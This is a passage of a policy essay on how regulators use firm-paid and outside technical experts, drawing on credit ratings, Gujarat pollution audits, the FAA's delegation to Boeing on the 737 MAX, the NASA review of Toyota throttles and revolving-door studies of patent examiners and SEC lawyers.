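Defenders of firm-paid analysis reply that nobody will buy reports from an analyst known for false ones, and they usually cite rating agencies as the example. Penn State's *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* describes a study by Bonsall, Karl Muller and colleagues that covered 537 companies between 2003 and 2015. The study examined what the researchers call soft adjustments, the part of a rating that depends on the agency's discretion rather than on verifiable financial results.

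Ratings were more accurate, timely and conservative for companies at higher risk of failing. Companies that later went bankrupt were much less likely to have a misleading rating. The researchers attribute this to the agencies putting their best analysts on risky companies, because mistakes about them are conspicuous. Bonsall accepts that these findings do not rule out bad ratings under the present system.

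The study is good evidence that agencies take more care when a mistake would embarrass them. It is weaker evidence about the effect of payment, because Moody's, S&P and Fitch have all charged issuers since the 1970s, and we don't know how they would rate the same companies if someone else paid. If the risk of embarrassment makes agencies more careful, they are presumably less careful where nobody is likely to notice a mistake.

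Gujarat offers a more direct test, since the back-checks measured each auditor's accuracy. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares the reports of 17 audit firms working under the old system with the back-checks. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the colleges found, although the difference was statistically significant for only seven. Some firms were roughly unbiased, while three under-reported by at least half a standard deviation, the worst by 1.5.

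Surprisingly, accurate auditors survived in a market where clients wanted low readings. They may even have earned more. The researchers found that an auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy received about 2,800 rupees more per audit than one at the 25th percentile, a difference equal to 12% of the average fee. With so few firms, this could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that plants with the more accurate of two such auditors faced 22% fewer costly penalties from the board, such as closure or loss of electricity.

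Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner plants hired reputable auditors to signal to the board that they had little to hide. The head of the board told the researchers that it could tell good auditors from bad ones. Dirtier plants bought cheap, inaccurate reports instead.

So reputation kept a few auditors honest but did not fix the market as a whole. It gave clean plants a reason to pay for accurate reports, when the regulator most needed accurate reports on dirty plants. It also worked only because the board already knew, presumably from its own inspections, whose reports to trust. A regulator with no independent source of knowledge could not reward good analysts this way.

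### One-off judgements about complex technology

In Gujarat, the auditors measured quantities that everyone defined in the same way. A college could return to the same outlet within a couple of weeks, repeat the measurement with the same method and compare the results. But competent analysts may disagree about what to measure when a regulator wants to know whether a new kind of battery is safe enough to sell, or whether the safeguards on an unreleased AI model would stop a determined criminal. The regulator may also ask only once about each product.

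Some parts of the Gujarat reform would still work without an agreed measurement. A regulator can choose the analyst and set a fee that covers the cost of doing the job properly. It can also compare the fee with a realistic estimate of the hours and equipment involved, because an evaluation priced at half the cost of the tests is suspicious in any field.

But random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified analysts. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were active, and they offered to do more work than was available under the new system. If only three laboratories can test a new product, choosing among them at random will not do much to stop a firm from trying to win favor with all three. Reassigning analysts every year would also waste a lot of effort where they need months to learn a client's system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods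 in such cases.

Back-checks also work for the factual parts of a report. Someone else can confirm that the analyst ran the tests, that the logs match the tables, and that the calculations give the same results when repeated. Back-checks are much less informative about opinions. In the previous section's example, three of ten analysts honestly blamed the test rig for two burnt battery cells. If a regulator picked two of the ten at random, they would disagree about 47% of the time, even with no bias. A contradictory second opinion is therefore a reason to examine the arguments, but provides little evidence about anyone's honesty.

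For the same reason, a bonus for accuracy would be a mistake here. The bonus in Gujarat rewarded auditors for matching a measurement. With no measurement to match, a bonus would reward experts for guessing what the next expert would say, and an analyst who spotted something unusual would lose money by reporting it.

A regulator would also find it harder to spot a problem from a single report on a single product. One particulate reading at 90% of the limit looks ordinary. The clue in Gujarat was that 73% of the reports fell just below the limit.

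Concern for reputation is also likely to restrain rating agencies less when they rate new and complicated products. Defaults are public, so an agency that rates thousands of ordinary companies builds up a record, but new products have no such history. Treasury & Risk's *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011) reported a study of Moody's data by scholars at three American universities. The study found that 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds defaulted over 30 years, compared with 27.2% of A-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans.

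The scholars thought that gap arose because Moody's favoured issuers who paid it more, but it could also reflect the difficulty of judging complex securities, or the financial crisis, which fell within the period. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Griffin and Tang that offers limited evidence against difficulty as the only cause. Within a single agency, the team that monitored complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them, so the agency had better judgements available than the ones it sold.

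Bonsall's point about information probably matters more for complex technology than for pollution. A college could take its own sample of the wastewater, but an analyst may need a commercial contract to see a developer's test records. A regulator that takes over paying the analyst should make sure, by law or in the contract, that the new analyst sees at least as much as the old one did.

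## Deciding which technical work the regulator must do itself

Many regulators don't have enough staff to do all their technical work themselves, though they might prefer to, since payment by a firm can distort what an analyst reports. *Use of External Experts by the Regulatory Body* (2013), the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide for nuclear regulators, accepts that some of them do have enough staff. Even those regulators would lose something by never consulting outside experts.

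### The case for using outsiders

Some skills are too rare, or needed too seldom, to justify a permanent post. Suppose a nuclear regulator needs an expert on earthquake faults for three months every five years, when someone proposes a new site. At $200,000 a year, a permanent geologist would cost $1 million over five years for about $50,000 worth of work, and would probably lose skill from lack of practice or leave.

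Work also arrives unevenly. If a regulator has staff for ten reviews a year and receives sixteen, it can delay six, rush them all or bring in help. Delay can put people at risk, because the new product may be safer than what they use while they wait.

People outside the regulator may also know the technology better. Engineers who built a system know which parts gave them trouble. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is highly critical of American aviation regulation, but it acknowledges that authorities around the world use manufacturers' employees for this reason. This argument is awkward because it most favours relying on people whose employer has the most to lose if they report a problem.

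Finally, the regulator's own staff can be wrong, and may have settled on an answer years ago. An outsider can give a second opinion.

### The informed-buyer standard

The IAEA guide lets a regulator buy help with nearly anything, including research, safety analysis, computer simulation, testing, inspection and even the drafting of regulations. But the regulator must make every decision on regulation and safety itself. It must also keep enough knowledge in each of its core functions to use the advice it buys. The guide calls such a regulator an "intelligent customer", or informed buyer.

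The regulator's staff need technical knowledge at every stage of an expert's contract. Before it starts, they have to notice a problem, decide whether they need help, and specify the work. While it runs, they supervise the expert without pushing for a particular answer. Afterwards, they evaluate the report, decide whether to use it, and record why.

In 2018 the IAEA replaced this guide with a broader one that keeps the same standard. The newer guide adds that a regulator should not delegate responsibility for its core functions, which include writing regulations, authorising facilities, assessing their safety, inspecting them and enforcing the rules. It still allows a regulator to permanently outsource work that is complex, specialised or infrequent. An outsider can therefore do the calculations for a safety assessment, but the regulator's staff must be able to judge those calculations and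 must take responsibility for the conclusion.

In practice, a regulator meets the standard if its staff could recognize and reject a bad report. If an analyst claimed that testing 300 battery cells without a fire ruled out failure rates above 1 in 10,000, an informed buyer would send the report back because the sample is far too small, but a regulator without the right staff would accept it.

The standard's weak point is the word "adequate". Neither guide gives a number of staff, so a regulator can sign every report it receives and claim to have evaluated them all. The guides also mainly cover experts who work for the regulator. A regulator probably needs to know more when it delegates to a firm's own employees, since they answer to the firm every day.

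### How Boeing's employees came to certify the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner before anyone can sell it. It has delegated part of this work for more than 50 years. In 2005 it created the present system, called Organization Designation Authorization, which took full effect four years later and works as follows:

1. The FAA authorises a company, such as Boeing, to run a unit that acts on the FAA's behalf.
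2. Boeing employees in the unit, known at the time as authorised representatives, use tests and inspections to decide whether parts of the aircraft meet FAA standards.
3. The FAA reviews their work, concentrating on the riskiest items, and issues the certificate.

Boeing therefore employed and paid the people who judged its designs. The House committee cites a finding by the Transportation Department's inspector general, reported for fiscal year 2012, that the new system had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving these people.

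The FAA meant to delegate work on low-risk, well-understood designs and to stay directly involved with anything new or critical to safety. For the 737 MAX, an updated version of an airliner first certified in 1967, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (about a third) in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The inspector general's count was slightly lower, at 42 employees, including 23 engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. If each had made just one finding a month, each FAA engineer would have had 750 a year to look at, or about three every working day, on top of their own certification work.

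### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

The 737 MAX included a new piece of flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

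On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off. The crashes killed all 346 people on the two aircraft.

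Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a small addition to an existing system, for use in unusual conditions at high speed. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. According to the inspector general's timeline of June 2020, key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change.

The FAA then commissioned an outside inquiry, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel included experts from the FAA and NASA, and Bellamy (2019) lists nine foreign members, including the aviation authorities of China, Brazil and Europe. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel's main conclusion was that the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did, and was too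 little involved, to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it.

The panel blamed both sides for this. It found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the system (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019) and that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design (Insurance Journal, 2019). With more specialists, the FAA would have been more likely to ask the questions that Boeing had not answered.

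The House committee found several cases in which Boeing's representatives did not pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to. Some had raised the problems inside Boeing and may have thought they had done their duty by telling a manager. The FAA had put these representatives where they would see problems first, but had not made sure they would report them to the agency.

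### Why the FAA's checks failed

In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure", and the international panel also found signs of it. The model in an earlier section suggests that a clean report from someone in this position needs more checking than a report of a fault.

The FAA was badly placed to do that checking. In 2015 the inspector general found that it had no comprehensive way to work out how many staff it needed for oversight. Its engineers and inspectors also lacked the guidance and data to focus on the biggest risks. They often reported minor matters such as paperwork errors, which an auditor can find without learning what the software does.

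In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, three unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan that, by their account, would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60% and rely more on audits after approval. They thought these audits would probably miss unsafe features, and that the aircraft would already be carrying passengers by then. The unions had jobs to protect, but their argument about timing was sensible, because a check after approval can limit the harm from a mistake but cannot prevent all of it.

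A similar failure had already occurred with another Boeing airliner, the 787. In 2013, after batteries on two 787s caught fire, authorities grounded the model worldwide for three and a half months. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire. The FAA had reviewed the assessment and missed the omission.

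An informed buyer needs managers who will act on what their staff tell them, so more engineers alone would not have solved every problem at the FAA. The House committee describes cases in which senior FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favour, on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff in 2020, 56% of those in the aircraft certification service believed that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

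The committee's report, written by Democratic staff, attributes the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Capture is less certain than incompetence, because Carpenter and Moss's test would require proof that Boeing weakened the oversight on purpose. The fact that experts were overruled is some evidence of that intent. But an office with 24 engineers and a misleading description of MCAS could have missed the danger even without being captured.

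### Boeing's delegated powers since the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA may no longer delegate findings on an airliner's critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to them. The agency must also approve the individual representatives, and it can fine managers who interfere with their work.

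The Act fits what went wrong with MCAS quite closely. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and react in time, and the FAA would now have to examine that assumption itself before delegating. But the FAA can apply the rule only to features it knows are critical, so it still depends on the manufacturer to describe them accurately.

The FAA also took back the power to certify that each new aircraft is fit to fly, which is separate from approving the design. It had let Boeing issue these certificates, but began issuing them itself for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks.

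Having FAA and Boeing inspectors alternate weeks is a good way to test a delegation, because both groups inspect aircraft from the same production lines. If the FAA's inspectors regularly find more faults than Boeing's, the FAA has a reason to look into Boeing's inspections. It can't make this comparison for a design, because a design is assessed only once.

The FAA renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years from June 2025, so it runs until mid-2028 unless the agency withdraws it.

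### The defence of delegation

Defenders of delegation point to the safety record. In August 2018, two months before the first crash, the FAA announced that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, cited this record after both crashes, saying there had been one fatality in 90 million flights carrying seven billion passengers.

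This safety record is good evidence that flying can be very safe under delegation, but weaker evidence that delegating 87% of the tasks on a new design is safe. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to it, often with aircraft that the FAA had certified before the present system existed. Both 737 MAX crashes happened to foreign airlines, so neither appears in the count. A new design can also have a serious flaw for years before the conditions that expose it occur. The House committee argues that the record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

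The other defence is cost. Elwell told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all certification itself. About 811 million passengers boarded domestic flights on US airlines that year, so that comes to roughly $2.20 per passenger, which is a lot for one agency but affordable for the industry. Finding 10,000 qualified people would be harder. Many would have to come from the manufacturers, where they now do much the same work, and the FAA would have to match what the manufacturers pay.

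Some of this spending would also do little for safety. Four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, and much of that work must have been routine. An FAA engineer who is checking a seat bolt already used on thousands of aircraft can't be reviewing new software. The defence is therefore a good argument against abolishing delegation, but it does not justify what the FAA delegated on the 737 MAX, because retaining the original 59 tasks instead of 12 would not have required 10,000 people.

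### When the road-safety regulator turned to NASA

A regulator that lacks a skill can also borrow it from a public expert body. In 2010 Toyota was recalling millions of cars that could accelerate unintentionally. Toyota blamed sticking accelerator pedals and floor mats that trapped the pedal. Some drivers and members of Congress suspected the electronic throttle, which uses software to control engine power based on the pedal's position.

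The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety in the US, asked NASA to investigate the throttle because it did not have the software specialists to settle the question itself. Carmakers in the US certify their own vehicles, so the agency had never had to approve the throttle before the cars went on sale.

NASA's engineers spent about ten months on the work, examining more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software and exposing cars to electromagnetic interference to see whether it would open the throttle. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic fault capable of causing the dangerous high-speed cases, but that this did not prove none could occur.

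Using NASA had clear advantages over asking Toyota's own engineers. NASA did not depend on Toyota for funding or future work, and it had its own experts on software that must not fail. But it still relied on Toyota for information, including the source code.

But the regulator was hardly an informed buyer. It had turned to NASA because it lacked the skills to do the work, and few of its staff could tell whether NASA had looked in the right places. In 2013 a software expert testified for the plaintiffs in an Oklahoma lawsuit that Toyota's code had faults that could cause unintended acceleration, and the jury found against Toyota. The plaintiffs were paying this expert, and a jury verdict is not a scientific finding. Still, a regulator needs its own software specialists to judge which expert is more convincing when two disagree.

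A National Research Council committee that studied the episode thought it unrealistic for the agency to employ specialists in every part of car electronics, and suggested a standing committee of outside advisers. Relying on outside advisers seems right for the rarest skills. But by 2010 software controlled the throttle in most new cars, so a car-safety regulator needed basic expertise in it on staff, and the agency had very little.

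NASA could take ten months because the cars were already on the road and the regulator was investigating complaints, but the FAA had to decide about MCAS before the 737 MAX entered service. A regulator that may need a public expert body's help with that kind of decision should arrange the help, and access to the firm's data, well before the firm applies for approval.

### A rule for sorting tasks

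A regulator can decide which tasks to keep by estimating what it stands to lose from a bad report. The expected loss is

p × (1 − d) × H

where p is the chance that the report is wrong, d is the chance that the regulator catches the error in time, and H is the harm if it doesn't.

Suppose a wrong answer would cause $1 billion of harm, and an outside analyst's report has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the regulator would catch nine errors in ten, the expected loss is $2 million. If it would catch only two in ten, the expected loss is $16 million. Suppose also that if the regulator's own staff did the work, there would be a 0.5% chance of an error that nobody catches, for an expected loss of $5 million. The regulator should hire the analyst if it would catch nine errors in ten. If it would catch only two in ten, it should do the work itself, as long as this costs no more than $11 million extra.

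Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but a regulator can usually answer three rougher questions in order:

1. **Could a wrong answer do serious harm before anyone corrects it?** If not, an outsider can do the work and staff can check a sample.
2. **Can someone else repeat the work before the decision?** If so, an outsider can do it, provided that someone independent actually repeats the important parts.
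3. **Could staff detect a bad report by studying it and the data behind it?** If so, an outsider can do the work under close supervision. If not, the regulator should do it in-house, borrow a public expert body or withhold approval until it can judge the answer.

The table applies these questions to four tasks.

| Task | Harm from a wrong answer | Can someone repeat it? | Could staff detect a bad report? | Who should do it |
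| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure pollution in a factory's wastewater | Usually moderate, and a later reading can correct it | Yes, cheaply and within weeks | Often not from one report, but a repeat measurement would show it | An outside analyst, with random back-checks |
| Simulate how fire spreads between cells in a new home battery | Serious | Yes, with the model and the test data | Yes, if some of them can run such models | An outside analyst; staff set the assumptions and a second team reruns the worst cases |
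| Assess the hazards of new software that can override a pilot | Catastrophic | Only with months of work and full access to the design | Only if they have followed the design closely | In-house experts, with a public expert body for skills they lack |
| Judge whether an unreleased AI model's safeguards would stop a determined criminal | Possibly catastrophic, and hard to reverse if the developer publishes the model | Partly; another team may try different attacks | Not reliably, since a clean report may reflect a weak attempt | In-house experts or a public expert body; outside testers add further attempts |

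These answers depend on the regulator as well as the task. If nobody at a regulator can run a fire simulation, the regulator should not buy one to help it decide about a dangerous product, however good the analyst is. Regulators also get worse at detecting problems as the number of reports grows. Overseeing any one of the 79 tasks delegated to Boeing might have looked manageable, but 24 engineers had to oversee them all.

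The list leaves out the decision to approve the product and the sorting, because the regulator must handle both itself in every case. If the regulator accepts the firm's description of a feature as minor, the firm has in effect chosen who will examine that feature.

The regulator also needs to reconsider which work it must do itself whenever the design changes. The FAA might reasonably have left the review of MCAS, as Boeing first described it, to Boeing's representatives. But it should have taken the review back once MCAS could move the stabiliser four times as far based on a single sensor's readings.

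Staff should also keep some of the work that the rule would let them delegate. An engineer who has never run a fire simulation will struggle to find errors in someone else's, and an engineer who hasn't run one in ten years may do little better. A regulator could run perhaps one in ten routine simulations itself, even when an outside analyst would be cheaper, and treat the extra cost as training.

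## Building an in-house staff that stays independent

A regulator's own experts earn the same salary whether or not a firm likes their findings. But they may hope to work for the firm later, depend on it for information, or come to think like the people who work there. Most of the evidence on how independent these experts are comes from the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate, known as the revolving door.

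### Patent examiners and the firms that later hired them

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Most inventors apply through a law firm, and these firms like to hire former examiners. After two years at the office, an examiner typically earns $75,000 to $104,000 a year, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched more than a million patent applications with the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted applications from their future employers at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher, depending on the statistical controls. The lowest estimate comes from comparing how the same examiner treated the future employer and other firms, while allowing for some firms filing better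 applications than others.

Examiners could hardly have produced this gap by picking out a favourite firm's easy applications, because the office distributes applications more or less at random within each specialist unit. But an examiner who admired a firm's work might both approve more of it and want a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for signs that the hope of a job came first:

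- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might equally have applied for work. With the strictest controls, the difference was 5 percentage points.
- The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring. They took on three times as many examiners in a strong year like 2005 as in 2009.
- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, which helps to predict where they would end up working. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

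The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality. All of this is difficult to explain unless examiners hoped for a job. But Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern, so examiners and firms need not have made an explicit deal.

The patent office also gave its examiners unusual freedom. Supervisors had to review every decision by a junior examiner, but they were busy and had reasons to keep output high, so the review was mostly a formality. A regulator that seriously rechecks its staff's decisions might see less favouritism.

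### When the prospect of a job makes officials tougher

An official can also impress future employers by being good at the job. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, 2014) tested this idea on trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets. They followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misstated company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms, many of which defend companies against the SEC.

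These lawyers won higher damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, and did about as well on other measures. If they had been currying favour, their results should have been weaker. Those who joined firms specialising in SEC cases were tougher still. Damages were 28% higher for lawyers whose firms were at the 75th percentile of specialisation than for those whose firms were in the middle of the range. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7% more likely.

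deHaan and colleagues doubt that talent alone explains why some lawyers win more and get better job offers, because lawyers who left for less specialised firms were not as tough. The distinction between talent and effort may not matter much to a regulator deciding whether to restrict outside jobs.

A bigger limitation is that the study starts only once the SEC has filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a law firm could have let an investigation lapse before then. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, raised this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues had no data on dropped investigations, but they checked cases with heavy media coverage, which the SEC would have found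 hard to drop, and found no sign that lawyers were more lenient. They did find weaker enforcement on some measures among specialist-bound lawyers who worked in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff.

The study also leaves out the SEC's leaders. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) consider the evidence on ordinary SEC staff inconclusive and examine the risk of capture among senior officials.

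The patent and SEC findings are compatible. The strongest patent results show that an examiner treated one firm better than others. The SEC study compares lawyers' overall records, so it could miss a lawyer who was tough on nearly everyone but went easy on one future employer.

The jobs also differ in what a future employer can see. An SEC lawyer who beats one law firm in court demonstrates that skill to every other firm, while a patent examiner who refuses an application mainly annoys the firm that filed it. This difference probably explains why researchers' conclusions about the revolving door vary by agency, as *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) finds.

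A regulator can check whether its officials treat firms that later hire them differently from other firms. When an official leaves for a firm, a colleague can review the official's recent decisions about that firm and compare them with similar decisions about its rivals. US law already requires credit rating agencies to review an analyst's past ratings when the analyst joins a company he or she rated.

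### Supervisors who work beside the firm

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks and places staff in the banks' offices. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia and former banker, told a Senate hearing that the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, had called him in late spring 2009 to commission a study of how supervisors had handled risks to the financial system (Beim, 2014). Beim interviewed the supervisors and their colleagues.

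Beim's 2009 report described excessive deference to the banks. CU Times' *N.Y. Fed Report Stirs Corporate CU Failures* (2014) quotes a passage in which some interviewees blamed this on a lack of seniority, training, experience and confidence among the managers responsible for each bank. One supervisor claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

Three weeks is very little time to earn a job offer, so the remark fits better with Kwak's idea of a shared outlook, or with junior staff needing information from bankers who outrank them and know more. But Beim's report relies on interviews with people who already knew how the financial crisis had turned out, and it can't show how often deference changed a supervisor's decision.

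The report became public through a lawsuit by Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner who had secretly recorded meetings while helping supervise Goldman Sachs. She claimed that the New York Fed had fired her for following the report's recommendations. The New York Fed denied her claims, and a court dismissed the suit in 2014, so her case is weak evidence on whether the Fed punished independence.

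Deference can affect senior managers too. In August 2019, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was testing a type of electrical explosion that can start fires in nuclear plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated a private meeting that month at which industry representatives asked managers to halt the tests, purportedly because the procedures were inadequate. A manager agreed and stopped the tests the same day. The NRC later ran them under essentially the same procedures, and repeating the work cost about $377,000.

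The inspector general concluded that undocumented contacts had influenced the decision. NRC rules discouraged technical discussions at such meetings and required advance notice and a written summary of any meeting about a specific regulatory decision. Such rules take some staff time and may make firms less candid, but they let other experts object before a manager acts on one side's account.

### What inspectors' discretion is worth

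One way to stop an official from favouring a firm is to take away the official's choices. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) measured what a regulator can lose by doing this. They worked with the pollution board in Gujarat, the Indian state where they had run the audit experiment, to study the board's own inspectors.

The experiment covered 960 heavily polluting plants, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a project page from J-PAL, a research network based at MIT. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of them to extra inspections. Each of these plants would receive at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average. The board's staff could not choose which of these plants received the extra visits.

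This more than doubled the number of inspections but improved compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the board chose itself. When the board used its own judgement, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest ones ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections targeted by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

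A regulator can check whether its inspectors are neglecting certain firms by choosing some inspections at random. Suppose it makes 100 inspections and chooses 20 of them this way. If a targeted inspection does three times as much good as a random one, the regulator gives up about 13% of the benefit of targeting all 100. The real loss is probably smaller, because the regulator would drop the 20 least promising targeted inspections.

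The experiment concerned only which plants to visit. An inspector can have wide discretion over that choice and very little over what to report, and back-checks can verify the reports. Duflo and colleagues also judged the board's information on pollution to be poor, so its targeting had plenty of room for improvement.

### Remedies and what they cost

The table matches the main weaknesses of an in-house staff with remedies for them.

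| Weakness | Remedy | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms hire away the best specialists | Special pay scales | A higher wage bill and resentment among staff on ordinary pay |
| Specialists must become managers to be promoted | A technical career ladder, with senior grades for people who manage nobody | More senior posts, and a fair way to judge technical merit |
| Officials hope to work for a firm they oversee | A cooling-off period, and a recheck of leavers' decisions | Harder recruitment; staff time for rechecks |
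| Inspectors grow close to one firm | Rotation | Loss of site knowledge; moving costs |
| Managers overrule specialists | Recorded dissent, with a written reply | Slower decisions; time spent on weak objections |
| Staff own shares in regulated firms | A ban and regular disclosure | Administration, and some loss of privacy and investment choice |

Better pay attracts applicants and also strengthens officials' incentive to report honestly. The official in the earlier example could earn $200,000 a year more at a firm. If the regulator raises the official's salary by $50,000, that premium falls to $150,000, and the expected loss from a strict finding falls from $268,000 to about $201,000. The official also has a better job to lose if anyone exposes a false finding. The threshold, meaning the chance of detection at which honesty starts to pay, drops from 27% to about 15%. Giving 100 specialists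 this raise would cost $5 million a year.

Most public bodies cannot simply do this because they share a pay scale with the rest of government. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee thought ministers might need to give British regulators more freedom to pay outside the scales for digital and technological skills. In the United States, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends special pay rates for the NRC and routes to leadership for technical staff. The Alliance promotes advanced reactors, so it has an interest in faster licensing, but that would also require capable reviewers.

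A technical ladder is probably the cheapest of these reforms for a small agency. If an agency's best software engineer can get a raise only by running a department, the agency loses that engineer to management or to industry. A technical ladder would also help with the problem Beim's interviewees described, because senior specialists are less likely than junior ones to defer to a bank's executives.

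Cooling-off periods are popular, but a short one may change little. If the official in the example has to wait a year before earning the $200,000-a-year premium, its present value falls by only 7%. The expected loss from a strict finding is then $248,000, and the threshold falls from 27% to 25%. Many rules are weaker than a full year's wait. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* describes the case of Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC. For a year, he could not personally appear before the SEC on behalf of clients, but he could join a law firm at once and advise colleagues behind the scenes.

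A longer ban would have a stronger effect but would deter applicants. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results do not justify one, because good people might never join the patent office if they could not later use what they had learned there. A narrower rule might bar officials only from joining a firm whose product they had recently assessed. This would leave most of the job market open, although in an industry with three firms it could still rule out a third or more of the jobs.

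Recruiting from industry seems less worrying than having staff leave for it. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not, though in a smaller sample. A regulator can reasonably hire a firm's engineers as long as it keeps them away from their former employer's products for a while.

### Rotation at American nuclear plants

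The NRC stations inspectors permanently at American nuclear power plants. This lets them observe the plant every day, but it also keeps them in constant contact with the same people. The evidence from bond ratings and factory audits described earlier suggests that long relationships make findings more lenient.

The programme began in 1978. In NRC (1997), the agency's staff told its commissioners that a five-year limit on each posting appeared to have helped inspectors remain objective. But they planned to test a seven-year limit, to balance objectivity and experience. If a new inspector needs a year to learn a plant, learning would take up a third of a three-year posting, a fifth of a five-year posting and a seventh of a seven-year posting.

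The rules that the inspector general examined limit an inspector's posting at a plant to seven years. But in 2024 the NRC revised a separate manual to let managers give an inspector another posting at the same plant, even without a break in between. In deciding, managers could consider whether other qualified people were available and how many of the plant's senior leaders had changed.

Someone then complained about an inspector who had finished a posting at one plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its operator, and taken a posting at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The inspector general found no breach of policy but criticised the NRC for leaving the two sets of guidance inconsistent. As the case shows, rotation is hard to keep up because it requires spare qualified people, and when a regulator runs short of them, the limit is one of the easiest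 rules to relax.

Rotation can also be too frequent. Staff who change subject every two years will stay independent of the firms they oversee but may never learn enough to challenge them.

### Letting specialists put disagreement on record

FAA managers overruled their own engineers on Boeing's designs. A formal right to dissent might have made this harder, though better pay or rotation would not have prevented it. The NRC lets employees file a written "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews before a senior manager replies. Because the record lets an inspector general or a court see later that the agency knew about a problem, it also gives the manager a reason to consider the objection carefully.

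Reviewing dissents takes time, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance wants the NRC to match the effort it puts into each one to the importance of the safety issue. That makes sense as long as a manager who has lost patience with an objection does not also decide how important the issue is. Someone outside the manager's chain of command could make that judgement in a day or two.

### Paying in-house staff with industry money

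The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses industry money to pay many of the people who review new drugs. By the early 1990s, patients and companies were complaining about long waits for approval. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviews and spend the money on more reviewers. In return, the FDA committed to deadlines. It now aims to finish 90% of standard reviews within ten months and 90% of priority reviews within six. For most new drugs, it allows a further 60 days at the start.

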